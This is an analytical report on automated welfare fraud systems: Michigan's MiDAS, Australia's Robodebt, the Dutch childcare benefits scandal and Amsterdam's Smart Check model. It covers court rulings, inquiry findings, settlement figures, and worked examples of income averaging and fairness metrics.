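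Claimants did worse in federal court, although an earlier case, *Zynda v. Arwood*, had ended in a settlement that committed the agency to reviewing the old findings. In *Cahoo*, the Sixth Circuit ruled in 2023 that Moffett-Massey and Geskey were immune. Only four individual claims remained by then, and the majority found that each of those people had been sent notices and given a chance to appeal before losing any money. No earlier case had clearly made that unlawful. The same judges called MiDAS "difficult to defend as a matter of policy" and said it made no sense to let a computer program decide what a person had intended.

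The vendors blamed the agency. FAST Enterprises, which built the system, said it had only coded the state's rules, and CSG said it had no power to set policy. Both argued that human examiners had decided most of the plaintiffs' cases. The district court accepted that the agency had the final say but let the claims against both firms proceed because they had worked closely with the agency on the system. Those claims were still pending when the Sixth Circuit ruled.

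### What came after

The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015, shortly after the Labor Department learned of the practice. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on mismatches a computer identified. Laws passed in 2017 cut the penalties sharply and delayed interest on overpayments until a year after a final order.

MiDAS stayed in use for processing claims. During the pandemic, the risk to honest claimants shifted from being wrongly told to repay benefits to never receiving them. In December 2022 the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments in nearly 80 percent of them, according to state auditors cited by Michigan Capitol Confidential. Many of those holds were probably justified, because criminal gangs were attacking unemployment programmes across the country.

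The agency chose the consulting firm Deloitte to replace MiDAS under a $78 million contract. Bridge Michigan reported in early 2023 that the new system would take two years to put into operation once the contract was final, and it is unclear whether the system has fully replaced MiDAS. Collections led to another lawsuit, and in May 2025 a judge approved a $55 million settlement affecting more than 23,000 workers who had filed claims since March 2020, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025). The judge also told the agency to resume collecting certain overpayments that he had earlier ordered it not to collect.

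## Australia's Robodebt scheme

Like Michigan's MiDAS, Australia's Department of Human Services used averaged wages to accuse people of owing money, but it often averaged them over a year instead of a quarter. The scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It is unusually well documented because the government had to give more than 958,000 documents to a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

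### How averaging invents a debt

The department compared the earnings that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with the tax office's records of what employers had paid them over a longer period. It spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights in that period. If the result was higher than the earnings someone had reported, the department suspected an overpayment.

Suppose a single woman without children works for 13 fortnights of the 2016–17 tax year, earning A$2,000 a fortnight. For the other 13, she is out of work, receives Newstart Allowance (the main unemployment benefit at the time), and correctly reports no earnings. Her wages for the year total A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those when she had no job.

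In late 2016 Newstart paid her up to $528.70 a fortnight. She could earn $104 a fortnight before her payment fell. It then fell by 50 cents for each dollar she earned between $104 and $254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that.

| Each fortnight on benefit | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $1,000.00 |
| Benefit lost on income from $104 to $254 | $0 | $75.00 |
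| Benefit lost on income above $254 | $0 | $447.60 |
| Benefit due | $528.70 | $6.10 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $522.60 |

Over 13 fortnights, she appears to owe $6,793.80, although she was paid exactly what she was due. Averaging also halves her income for the months when she worked, but that doesn't reduce the debt because she wasn't claiming then. For someone who received a part-benefit while working, averaging could make the debt too low as well as too high.

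Income averaging works only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method is especially likely to fail for students, because the academic and tax years do not coincide. The law assessed income by the fortnight so that people would get help when they most needed it.

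The department had some warning that averaging increased debts. A planning document from December 2014 recorded an increase of 13.06 percent, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme.

### From last resort to default

Human Services had used averaging before, but a compliance officer would usually contact the recipient and seek information from employers first, and would average only if a thorough search had not produced enough evidence. This process was slow, and the department could review only about 30,000 of its highest-risk cases a year, while the tax data for 2013–14 alone showed mismatches for 260,000 people. The department now planned 866,857 reviews in three years, roughly ten times the old rate.

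To reach that number, the department dropped the search and sent people a notice asking them to explain the mismatch. If they didn't, it averaged their income and demanded the money. In an early pilot, 60 percent of people did not respond. The software was not ready, so staff applied the averaging by hand. Their involvement gave recipients no protection, because they followed the same rule that the computer later followed.

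The reviews went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so someone who received a notice in late 2016 might need payslips from a job that had ended six years earlier. In 2016, a budget savings law also removed a six-year limit on suing to recover benefit debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended restoring that limit. Shifting the burden of finding old pay records to recipients is hard to excuse, because the department could legally have asked employers for them itself.

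By Christmas 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ. It could deduct debts from later benefits, take tax refunds or recover money from bank accounts. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, lost $11,500 from her account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026).

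### The savings and the bill

The 2015–16 budget included a package called "Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments", which the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. It expected most of the savings to come from Robodebt. Officials had estimated that the averaging proposal would save about $1.2 billion gross.

The government eventually claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people without a legal basis, and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest settlement, gives these figures in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The averages are about $4,100 claimed per person and $2,000 collected from each person who paid. Some of these people still owed something when the department recalculated their debts without averaging, so they had been overpaid.

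After the scheme ended, the government cancelled the debts based on averaging and promised to refund what it had wrongly collected. In 2020 it agreed to pay a further $112 million to settle a class action, and Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia approved the settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, and Beach approved the agreement in June 2026. Of this, $475 million is for compensation, but $35 million of that goes to the company that funded the litigation. About 125,000 claimants will share the remaining $440 million, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. That is an average of roughly $3,500 each.

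Claimants the government took money from can accept a fixed $1,750 without proving any loss. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get $1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. People who became mentally ill after a debt contributed to the death of someone close to them can also claim. People get nothing if the department calculated their debts from income details they had supplied. Beach expected the last individual payments to be made by July 2028.

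The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The original $1.763 billion in debts and the two settlements add up to almost exactly that. If the figure was calculated this way, it overstates the loss, because about $1 billion of it is money the government never collected and had no right to. The settlements still cost the government $660 million, on top of the refunds and the cost of running the scheme.

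### Who was told, and what they did

Human Services devised the scheme and paid the benefits, but the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefit policy and law. Officials from the two departments discussed the idea in October 2014. Two people from Social Services told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that they had found the idea laughable or so bad that they wanted to swear, but they did not say so to their colleagues at Human Services.

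On 7 November David Mason, a policy official at Social Services, advised his department that averaging "does not accord with legislation". He warned that the debts could be wrong, that nobody could defend them in court and that the proposal might discourage people from appealing. On 18 December a department lawyer wrote, more cautiously, that a debt calculated in this way "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

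In January 2015 Andrew Whitecross of Social Services told Human Services by email that his department did not support the proposal, which was inaccurate and probably unlawful, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. On 12 February Human Services sent its minister, Marise Payne, and the social services minister, Scott Morrison, a document that included advice that the law would have to change. Morrison signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should develop the proposal and work on the necessary changes.

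Parliament never changed the law. On 26 February Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, told her counterpart Malisa Golightly that the government would need legislation to change how it calculated income. The next day Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager in charge of the proposal, falsely told two Social Services officials that it no longer involved averaging. He had the draft reworded to remove any mention of averaging and to state that the new approach would not change how income was assessed. Cabinet's budget committee approved the proposal on 25 March, with a checklist indicating that no legislation was needed.

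By early 2017 the problem was public, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry. According to the Royal Commission, Wilson met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January but did not mention the 2014 legal advice. Her department later sent them that advice with a new opinion supporting the scheme. The Royal Commission found that the new opinion was wrong and resulted from pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. The department also falsely suggested that the 2014 advice had concerned a different proposal. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating within the law.

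The government kept using income averaging for another two and a half years, although tribunal members had repeatedly rejected debts calculated that way. It stopped after the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, told it in September 2019 that aspects of the method did not comply with social security law.

### The officials' replies and the corruption findings

The Royal Commission referred six people to the anti-corruption body, which published its conclusions in March 2026. The anti-corruption body found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Withnell by deceiving Social Services and Wilson by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared Morrison and three officials of corruption. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial, which left too little admissible evidence.

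Withnell said he had believed that staff would average someone's income only after a full investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission rejected this, because the department could never have investigated so many cases by hand and had based its cost estimates on automatic averaging. But the commission did not find that he had set out to mislead cabinet. It thought his colleagues might by then have persuaded him that the scheme needed no new law.

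The commission could not find a strong motive for his deceit. It thought the most likely explanation was that Golightly's demands had worn him down. Many witnesses described her as controlling and frightening to work for. She died before either inquiry began, so she could not give her side.

Kathryn Campbell, who ran Human Services, said she had about 34,000 staff and 58 budget proposals to deal with, and had left this one to Golightly. She also said it was up to Social Services to decide whether the law had to change. The Royal Commission had concluded that she knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent, partly because the government could not make the promised savings without averaging. The anti-corruption investigators accepted her account instead.

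They also accepted the explanation of Annette Musolino, the department's chief lawyer, for a mistake she made in 2018. She had told the department's new head that officials were entitled to rely on the best evidence available at the time, as though this were an established legal principle. Musolino said she was repeating what her own specialist lawyers had told her.

The two inquiries differed most sharply over Morrison. The Royal Commission said he had allowed cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the legal objection had disappeared. He replied that departments often disagreed early on and that ministers relied on them to settle their differences before a proposal reached cabinet. The National Anti-Corruption Commission agreed with him, noting that the scheme was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget submission.

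In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (Morrison, 2026), the former minister says the investigation also showed that his evidence about a long-standing practice of averaging was "not untrue". This is only partly right, because the investigators found that the practice had existed as a last resort but did not decide whether anyone had told Morrison about it before cabinet approved the scheme.

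### Saving money, breaking the law and doing harm

The scheme was clearly intended to save money. In January 2015 Morrison said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and he linked his portfolio to balancing the budget. Senior officials knew what he wanted. The Royal Commission described public servants going to great lengths for ministers "on a quest for savings", in a passage reproduced in Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

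Those savings depended on treating a person's failure to reply as grounds for a debt. Investigating every case properly would have required far more staff, which would have reduced or eliminated the savings. The incentive to save money clearly shaped the scheme's objective. There was also a political incentive to avoid changing the law, because senior officials generally thought that a proposal needing the Senate's approval was less likely to go ahead. Morrison denied asking anyone to avoid legislation, and the investigators found no evidence that he had.

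It is harder to establish who knew that the scheme was illegal. Jason Ryman and Scott Britton, who developed the proposal under Withnell, thought that averaging the income of someone who had not replied was no different in principle from the old practice of averaging as a last resort. Both inquiries accepted that they believed this. By the time cabinet met, two of the Social Services officials who had objected in January had come to agree. The belief was convenient but wrong, and nobody sought an independent legal opinion that might have corrected it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought that competent advice would very probably have stopped the scheme from going ahead as it did.

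The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that budget proposals include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation, and the government says it has made this change. The commission also wanted departments to document the assumptions behind their estimates of savings from compliance measures. It wanted them to publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that outside experts could check them.

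Neither inquiry based its main findings on a wish to harm recipients. The Royal Commission was struck by how little thought officials had given to the scheme's effect on recipients. Yet staff had foreseen that some debts would be false. According to one person who worked on the proposal, discussions with the department's lawyers in 2014 produced a consensus that the risk of inaccurate debts already existed and that reviews and appeals would deal with it. That reasoning may have been tolerable for a small number of cases that an officer had investigated, but it was much weaker for hundreds of thousands of cases that nobody had investigated.

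The case against the government is stronger from 2017, when ministers and officials could see what was happening from press reports of suicides and of debts that people did not owe. The Royal Commission found that Alan Tudge, then the minister for human services, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Tudge rejected that finding. The government kept the scheme after these reports, which suggests that it was prepared to accept the harm, but not that it wanted it.

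### Misfeasance in public office

In Australian law, the civil claim of misfeasance in public office covers this kind of indifference. The person suing must show that an official did something invalid while purporting to carry out public duties, and that it caused the person harm. Carelessness is not enough. The official must have known that the act was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and must also have intended the harm, known it was likely or consciously disregarded the risk.

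When Murphy approved the first settlement in 2021, he called Robodebt "a shameful chapter" in the administration of social security. He thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. He wrote that "one should usually choose a stuff up" over a conspiracy as an explanation.

He had not seen many of the documents that the Royal Commission later made public. In September 2024 two members of the class action used them to seek an appeal against the first settlement, so they could add a claim for misfeasance. They accused five senior officials, four at Human Services and one at Social Services. The government agreed to the larger settlement before the appeal was heard, so no court has decided whether any of the five committed misfeasance.

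Beach assessed the claim when he approved the new settlement. He thought the main dispute at trial would have been over what individual officials knew, which the lawyers would have had to infer from documents and events. If the claimants had succeeded on that point, he saw little difficulty in holding the government liable, because the officials were running its programme and collecting money for it. He considered the claim stronger for 2017 to 2019 than for 2015.

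## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority took back a whole year's childcare benefit over one small mistake. This could ruin a family even when the authority calculated the debt correctly, unlike in Australia, where the debts were wrong because of faulty arithmetic.

The benefit dates from 2005 and pays part of parents' childcare costs, with a larger share for lower incomes. About 583,000 households receive it, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The Ministry of Social Affairs sets the rules and the budget, and a division of the tax authority pays and recovers the money.

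### Paid first, checked later

Because childcare bills arrive during the year, parents claim the benefit for care that has just begun or is still to come. The tax authority had eight weeks to pay and generally did so before checking the claim. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), the Tweede Kamer's 2020 parliamentary inquiry report, found that until 2011 the authority's computer system was so inadequate that it checked claims only after payment, sometimes five years later; by then, the parents had spent the money.

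In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest court for benefit disputes, urged the government to let officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused because it wanted the benefits office to work mechanically, and exceptions would interfere with that.

Suppose two families each have a childcare bill of €12,000 for the year. The benefit covers 90 percent for the poorer family and 40 percent for the richer one, and each family pays €500 less than its share.

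| | Poorer family | Richer family |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit received in advance | €10,800 | €4,800 |
| Family's own share | €1,200 | €7,200 |
| Benefit due on the €11,500 actually paid | €10,350 | €4,600 |
| Repayment in proportion to the mistake | €450 | €200 |
| Repayment if the mistake cancels the year's benefit | €10,800 | €4,800 |

The tax authority could reclaim the full benefit over a single error, so a missing signature could leave parents with the same debt as a missing payment. Because the benefit rises as income falls, the poorest parents generally owed the most.

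People who could not repay could ask for a personal plan. If the poorer family could afford €50 a month, it would pay €1,200 over two years. The tax authority would then stop pursuing the rest, except by deducting it from benefits and tax refunds for another three years. But officials refused a plan if they thought the debt arose from intent or gross negligence. The family then had to repay everything in 24 monthly instalments of €450, each equal to the whole amount it should have owed. If it fell behind, the tax authority could seize its car or force the sale of its home.

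Officials rejected about two thirds of requests for a plan on this ground, according to notes that reached the responsible minister in 2019. Often no second official had looked at the case. A common reason was that a parent had reported late that the childcare had stopped.

### The all-or-nothing reading of the law

The law did not require the tax authority to cancel the whole benefit when parents had not paid their share. In 2009 the authority asked the state's lawyer whether it could do so. He answered that it could award a smaller benefit and should judge each case individually, though he thought the strict reading was arguable. The Tweede Kamer inquiry found that the tax authority chose the strict reading because it saw these parents as fraudsters.

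The Council of State upheld that choice, and officials then treated its rulings as proof that they had no alternative. The court changed its position only in October 2019. The government introduced proportional repayment that December.

### Group investigations

In 2013 the Dutch press exposed a Bulgarian gang that had claimed rent and health benefits using false addresses. In response, the tax authority set up a team, known by its Dutch initials as CAF, to pursue people who organised fraud. Its targets included childcare agencies. Its cases began with tips, for example from municipal health inspectors.

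Until mid-2016, the benefits office often responded to a CAF investigation by stopping payments to all of an agency's clients from a set date. Parents could keep the benefit by proving their entitlement, but officials demanded many documents, sent no reminders and treated small gaps as grounds for refusal. Senior managers assumed that 80 percent of the clients were at fault and 20 percent were honest. They had no figures to support this, and they accepted that honest parents would suffer.

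In the CAF 11 case, officials decided on 10 April 2014 to stop the benefits of about 302 parents who used Dadim, a childminding agency. Inspectors did not examine the agency's records until late May. The tax authority, its criminal investigators and prosecutors then concluded that Dadim had committed no fraud. Investigations of childcare agencies almost never led to prosecutions, but parents usually lost their benefits as a result.

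The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that staff also used nationality in these investigations. After a tip, they collected the nationalities of an agency's clients, including the second nationalities of Dutch citizens. In two cases they looked up all applicants of a particular nationality. The tax authority said that a surge of claims from one nationality could point to organised fraud, but only when combined with other signs. The regulator judged the practice discriminatory and unnecessary.

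### The risk model

The tax authority had also used a risk classification model since 2013 to choose individual claims to check. Staff trained it on past examples of correct and incorrect applications. It produced a scorecard that gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and its childcare. Each new or changed claim received a score between 0 and 1, and every month staff checked the 100 highest-scoring claims by hand. The tax authority said that in principle staff checked every claim above 0.8, so they may sometimes have checked more than 100.

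The official who opened the file could not see which indicators had produced the score. A high score could delay payment and lead to a request for documents, but it did not cancel the benefit. The tax authority said the purpose was to catch errors early and spare parents large repayments later, which was a sensible aim because it paid benefits before checking claims.

One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch, as the government's own auditors confirmed. The regulator confirmed its use from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said the indicator had been in use since 2013. Foreign nationality raised the risk score, though the head of the benefits office said it was never enough by itself to produce a high score.

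Nationality has some bearing on entitlement, because foreigners must be living in the Netherlands lawfully to receive the benefit. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, which would have been more relevant. The tax authority dropped the nationality indicator after retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors.

The evidence on income is weaker. The regulator's description of the model does not name low income as an indicator. For group investigations, however, officials did ask for each client's latest declared income, whether it had fallen by more than 10 percent and whether the client received other benefits. Poorer parents could also have scored higher in the model through other indicators. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) warns that a seemingly neutral fact, such as a postcode, can stand in for nationality or ethnicity. Such a fact could also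 stand in for poverty. Removing one column of data would not solve that problem, which Amsterdam later tried to address in its own fraud model.

The group investigations may also have influenced the model. In February 2014, managers decided to use CAF files to improve the selection of risky claims. If those files became training examples, the model would have learned partly from decisions officials made while presuming parents guilty.

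### What would have happened without the model

Most of the ruinous debts did not depend on the risk model. The tax authority adopted its all-or-nothing reading of the law four years before the model existed, and parents who had used the agency De Appelbloesem already faced demands for full repayment in 2010. Clients of another agency, Dadim, lost their benefits because of tips about the agency. CAF staff sometimes looked up risk scores to add to a tip, but the tax authority said staff did not use the scores to choose cases.

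The model determined which families faced a manual check. At 100 claims a month, staff would have checked about 3,100 over the 31 months for which the regulator confirmed the use of nationality. Choosing the same number at random would probably have exposed fewer foreigners to a check. Some families may have lost a whole year's benefit as a result of a check, but the all-or-nothing rule would have set the size of that loss. With proportional repayment, the poorer family in the example would have owed €450 whether officials had checked its file because of a model, a tip or random selection.

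Two Amnesty International publications differ on how much the model contributed to the scandal. *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) attributes false fraud accusations against tens of thousands of parents to the system. But *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), a Q&A about the same research, describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal, a description that fits the evidence better.

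### Checks that had to pay for themselves

In 2013 the finance ministry drew up a "business case" for stricter checks on benefits. The tax authority would receive €25 million a year for extra staff and had to earn it back each year by reducing benefit payments to people who were not entitled to them. The social affairs ministry supplied €16.5 million of this from its childcare budget. According to the Tweede Kamer inquiry, the managers of the benefits office used the target to guide their decisions until 2019.

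Blankestijn, who ran the office when the arrangement began, testified that the ministries wanted to get their money back through claims the office did not pay. He also said the savings came from ordinary work, such as turning down applicants who lived abroad, and that calling the arrangement a fraud business case had been a mistake.

On her second working day, in December 2018, his successor, Cleyndert, had to decide to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks. Staff who should have been handling them had spent the last months of the year on extra checks so that the office could meet its target. Checking other people's claims saved money, unlike hearing objections, so parents who might have been right waited longer.

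An official advisory committee called the arrangement an improper incentive that had led to a form of moral corruption. Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister in 2013, replied that a business case was harmless unless managers treated it as a target, and that he had not known they did.

This is strong evidence that incentives shaped the objective. The target rewarded the office for refusing or reducing claims, so it is most relevant to the individual checks that the model helped select. It cannot explain why the tax authority adopted the all-or-nothing reading in 2009. By late 2014, tax officials were proposing to recover only the missing contribution from parents who had not paid their share. Officials at Social Affairs, which had provided most of the €25 million, opposed the change. They had argued that parents were responsible for their own paperwork, and the inquiry did not show that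 they were protecting the savings.

### What ministers knew

Ministers received warnings for years, usually about one agency at a time. In October 2012 officials told Weekers that De Appelbloesem's clients could face debts as large as a typical annual salary. He wanted to collect only the missing contributions, but dropped the idea after the Council of State upheld full repayment that December. In February 2013 Lodewijk Asscher, the social affairs minister, received a memo that described the result as "sour" for parents. He testified that he should have asked what that meant.

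Eric Wiebes, who succeeded Weekers, supported a softer rule in 2014 but forgot to pursue it. In March 2017 a specialist in the benefits office recommended compensating the CAF 11 parents, but nobody told Wiebes. The national ombudsman published a damning report on 232 of those families that August. A month later Wiebes told parliament there was no sign the families had suffered unnecessary harm, an answer he has since called idiotic.

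The inquiry concluded that ministers had adopted the hard line on fraud without knowing how the benefits office was carrying it out. It described the political demand for action as overheated, and blamed parliament for passing rigid laws and the courts for failing to protect parents. A second inquiry reached a similar verdict in February 2024. The House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision* reported that all three branches of government had been blind to inhumane and unjust treatment. Its chair, Van Nispen (2024), found it bitter that the government had concentrated so much of its fraud control on income support, where people needed its protection.

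The 2020 inquiry did not rule on institutional racism, because parliament had left the use of nationality out of its remit. In November 2019 the advisory committee had found "institutional bias" in CAF 11, meaning that officials had prejudged a whole group of parents as suspects, whatever their origin. The data protection authority found discrimination, and pointed out that the use of personal data can discriminate unintentionally. Its evidence is closest to deliberate targeting in the two cases where staff looked up everyone of one nationality, although they did so after a tip about fraud.

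The tax authority made this harder to investigate. In July 2017 it told the regulator that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants. But in January 2020 it still had such data on 110,000 citizens, including 3,400 who had claimed childcare benefit. Aleid Wolfsen, the regulator's chair, said the tax authority had misled his staff several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*. The regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

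### Victims and compensation

By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 victims, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to parliament. Each was entitled to at least €30,000. About 60 percent of those who went through a full assessment received exactly that amount, and the average was about €40,400. The recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion, roughly 276 times the €25 million a year that the business case was meant to save. The government had budgeted €11.3 billion in total.

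These figures count parents recognised as victims, who were not necessarily harmed by software or even by the tax authority. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 of these parents were not really victims. That would be nearly half of the total. The dispute partly concerns parents who lost their benefit for not replying to letters that officials later could not prove they had sent.

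Sandra Palmen, the minister responsible for compensation, rejected the report as incorrect and incomplete in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She argued that postal records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent responded. Settling the question would mean reassessing everyone, which she refused to do because it would frighten parents and cause more delay. Her reasons are understandable, but without a reassessment the true number of victims remains unknown.

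Compensation has also been slow. By the end of 2025, judges had set the compensation office 17,937 deadlines for deciding cases, and it had missed 14,083 of them. More than 20,000 parents had asked for further damages by June 2026. The government wants to compensate everyone by the end of 2027, but one foundation that handles these claims was completing about 300 a month in September and needed to reach at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

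The state may also owe more to the victims' children. The cabinet plans to apologise in January 2027 to those the authorities took into care, according to Nieuws.nl's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026). In a judgment published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) ask the government about the ruling.

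## Fraud scores under fairness checks in Amsterdam and Britain

In 2019, as the national childcare benefits scandal was breaking, Amsterdam began designing its own welfare fraud score. Officials knew how such systems had gone wrong elsewhere and set out to avoid the same mistakes. This makes the project a good test of the design-defect explanation. If careless design causes most of the harm, a careful owner should be able to prevent it.

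Caseworkers in Amsterdam read welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from city policy adviser Harry Bodaar in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The article comes from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

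Amsterdam wanted its Smart Check software to take over the caseworker's first screening of welfare applications. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of their applications, and it thought it could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. It also had a modest financial motive. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year, and its entry in the Dutch algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, lists keeping welfare affordable among the aims, alongside sparing honest applicants.

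### The model and its training data

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how much each fact about an applicant adds to the score. It used 15 facts, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. A score above 0.56 meant the application was worth investigating.

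Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of them were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of the welfare population, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city admitted that the label depended on subjective judgment, so the model could learn any bias the officials had.

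### Four ways to measure fairness

The city gave Lighthouse Reports the model and its code. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned the totals. For the first version of the model, the results by nationality were:

| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
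| Share wrongly flagged among people whose files were fine | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Most of these figures suggest a bias against foreigners. But flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistakes, so by that measure alone the model would seem biased against the Dutch.

The measures disagree because officials had judged a larger share of the foreigners' files to be worth investigating. The table implies about 60 percent for foreigners and 47 percent for Dutch applicants. When these rates differ, no model that ever flags people wrongly can treat both groups equally on all four measures.

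Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that needless investigations do harm and that every group should bear the same amount of it. Meeting this standard can still leave honest people in one group more likely to be flagged than those in another. If the model had wrongly flagged exactly 15 percent of each group, it would have flagged about 37 percent of the foreigners whose files were fine, compared with 28 percent of the Dutch applicants whose files were fine.

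### Reweighting the past

Amsterdam first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged files, with no consequences for the applicants. Although nationality was not among its inputs, the model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag a foreigner than a Dutch citizen, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

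Amsterdam also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which agencies rarely do before they automate a task. Caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among files judged worth investigating, they gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and they did the reverse among files judged to be fine. This weakened the link in the training data between errors and characteristics more common among non-Western applicants. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers at picking out files worth investigating.

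However, reducing one disparity between groups can create another. In an invented example with 2,000 applicants, reweighting makes a model rely less on frequent moves, which are common among foreigners, and more on earlier benefit claims, which are common among Dutch parents.

| Applicants | Number | Wrongly flagged before | Wrongly flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch parents | 600 | 60 | 110 |
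| Dutch non-parents | 400 | 40 | 40 |
| Foreign parents | 400 | 90 | 80 |
| Foreign non-parents | 600 | 110 | 70 |
| **All Dutch** | 1,000 | 100 | 150 |
| **All foreign** | 1,000 | 200 | 150 |
| **All parents** | 1,000 | 150 | 190 |
| **All non-parents** | 1,000 | 150 | 110 |

The gap between nationalities disappears, so an official who compared only nationalities would call the new model fair. The total number of mistakes stays at 300. But parents, whom the old model wrongly flagged as often as everyone else, now make up nearly two thirds of the people wrongly flagged.

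Similarly, in Amsterdam, the first model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened the gap. The city had not looked at parenthood in its bias analysis. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned of this kind of problem, pointing out that a model could be fair to migrants as a whole and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

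A model that made fewer mistakes could narrow several gaps between groups at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it writes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. Reweighting, however, changes who bears the mistakes without necessarily reducing their number.

### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. When the model flagged an application, one enforcement employee checked whether it deserved an investigation, another carried out any investigation, and someone in a different department made the final decision.

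In the pilot, the model flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was hardly better at finding files that warranted investigation. Bias also returned, but in the opposite direction. The model was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreign ones.

More than half of the training files had been worth investigating, so the model greatly overestimated how many ordinary applicants would be, and it flagged too many of them. Lighthouse Reports thinks the 0.56 cutoff was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

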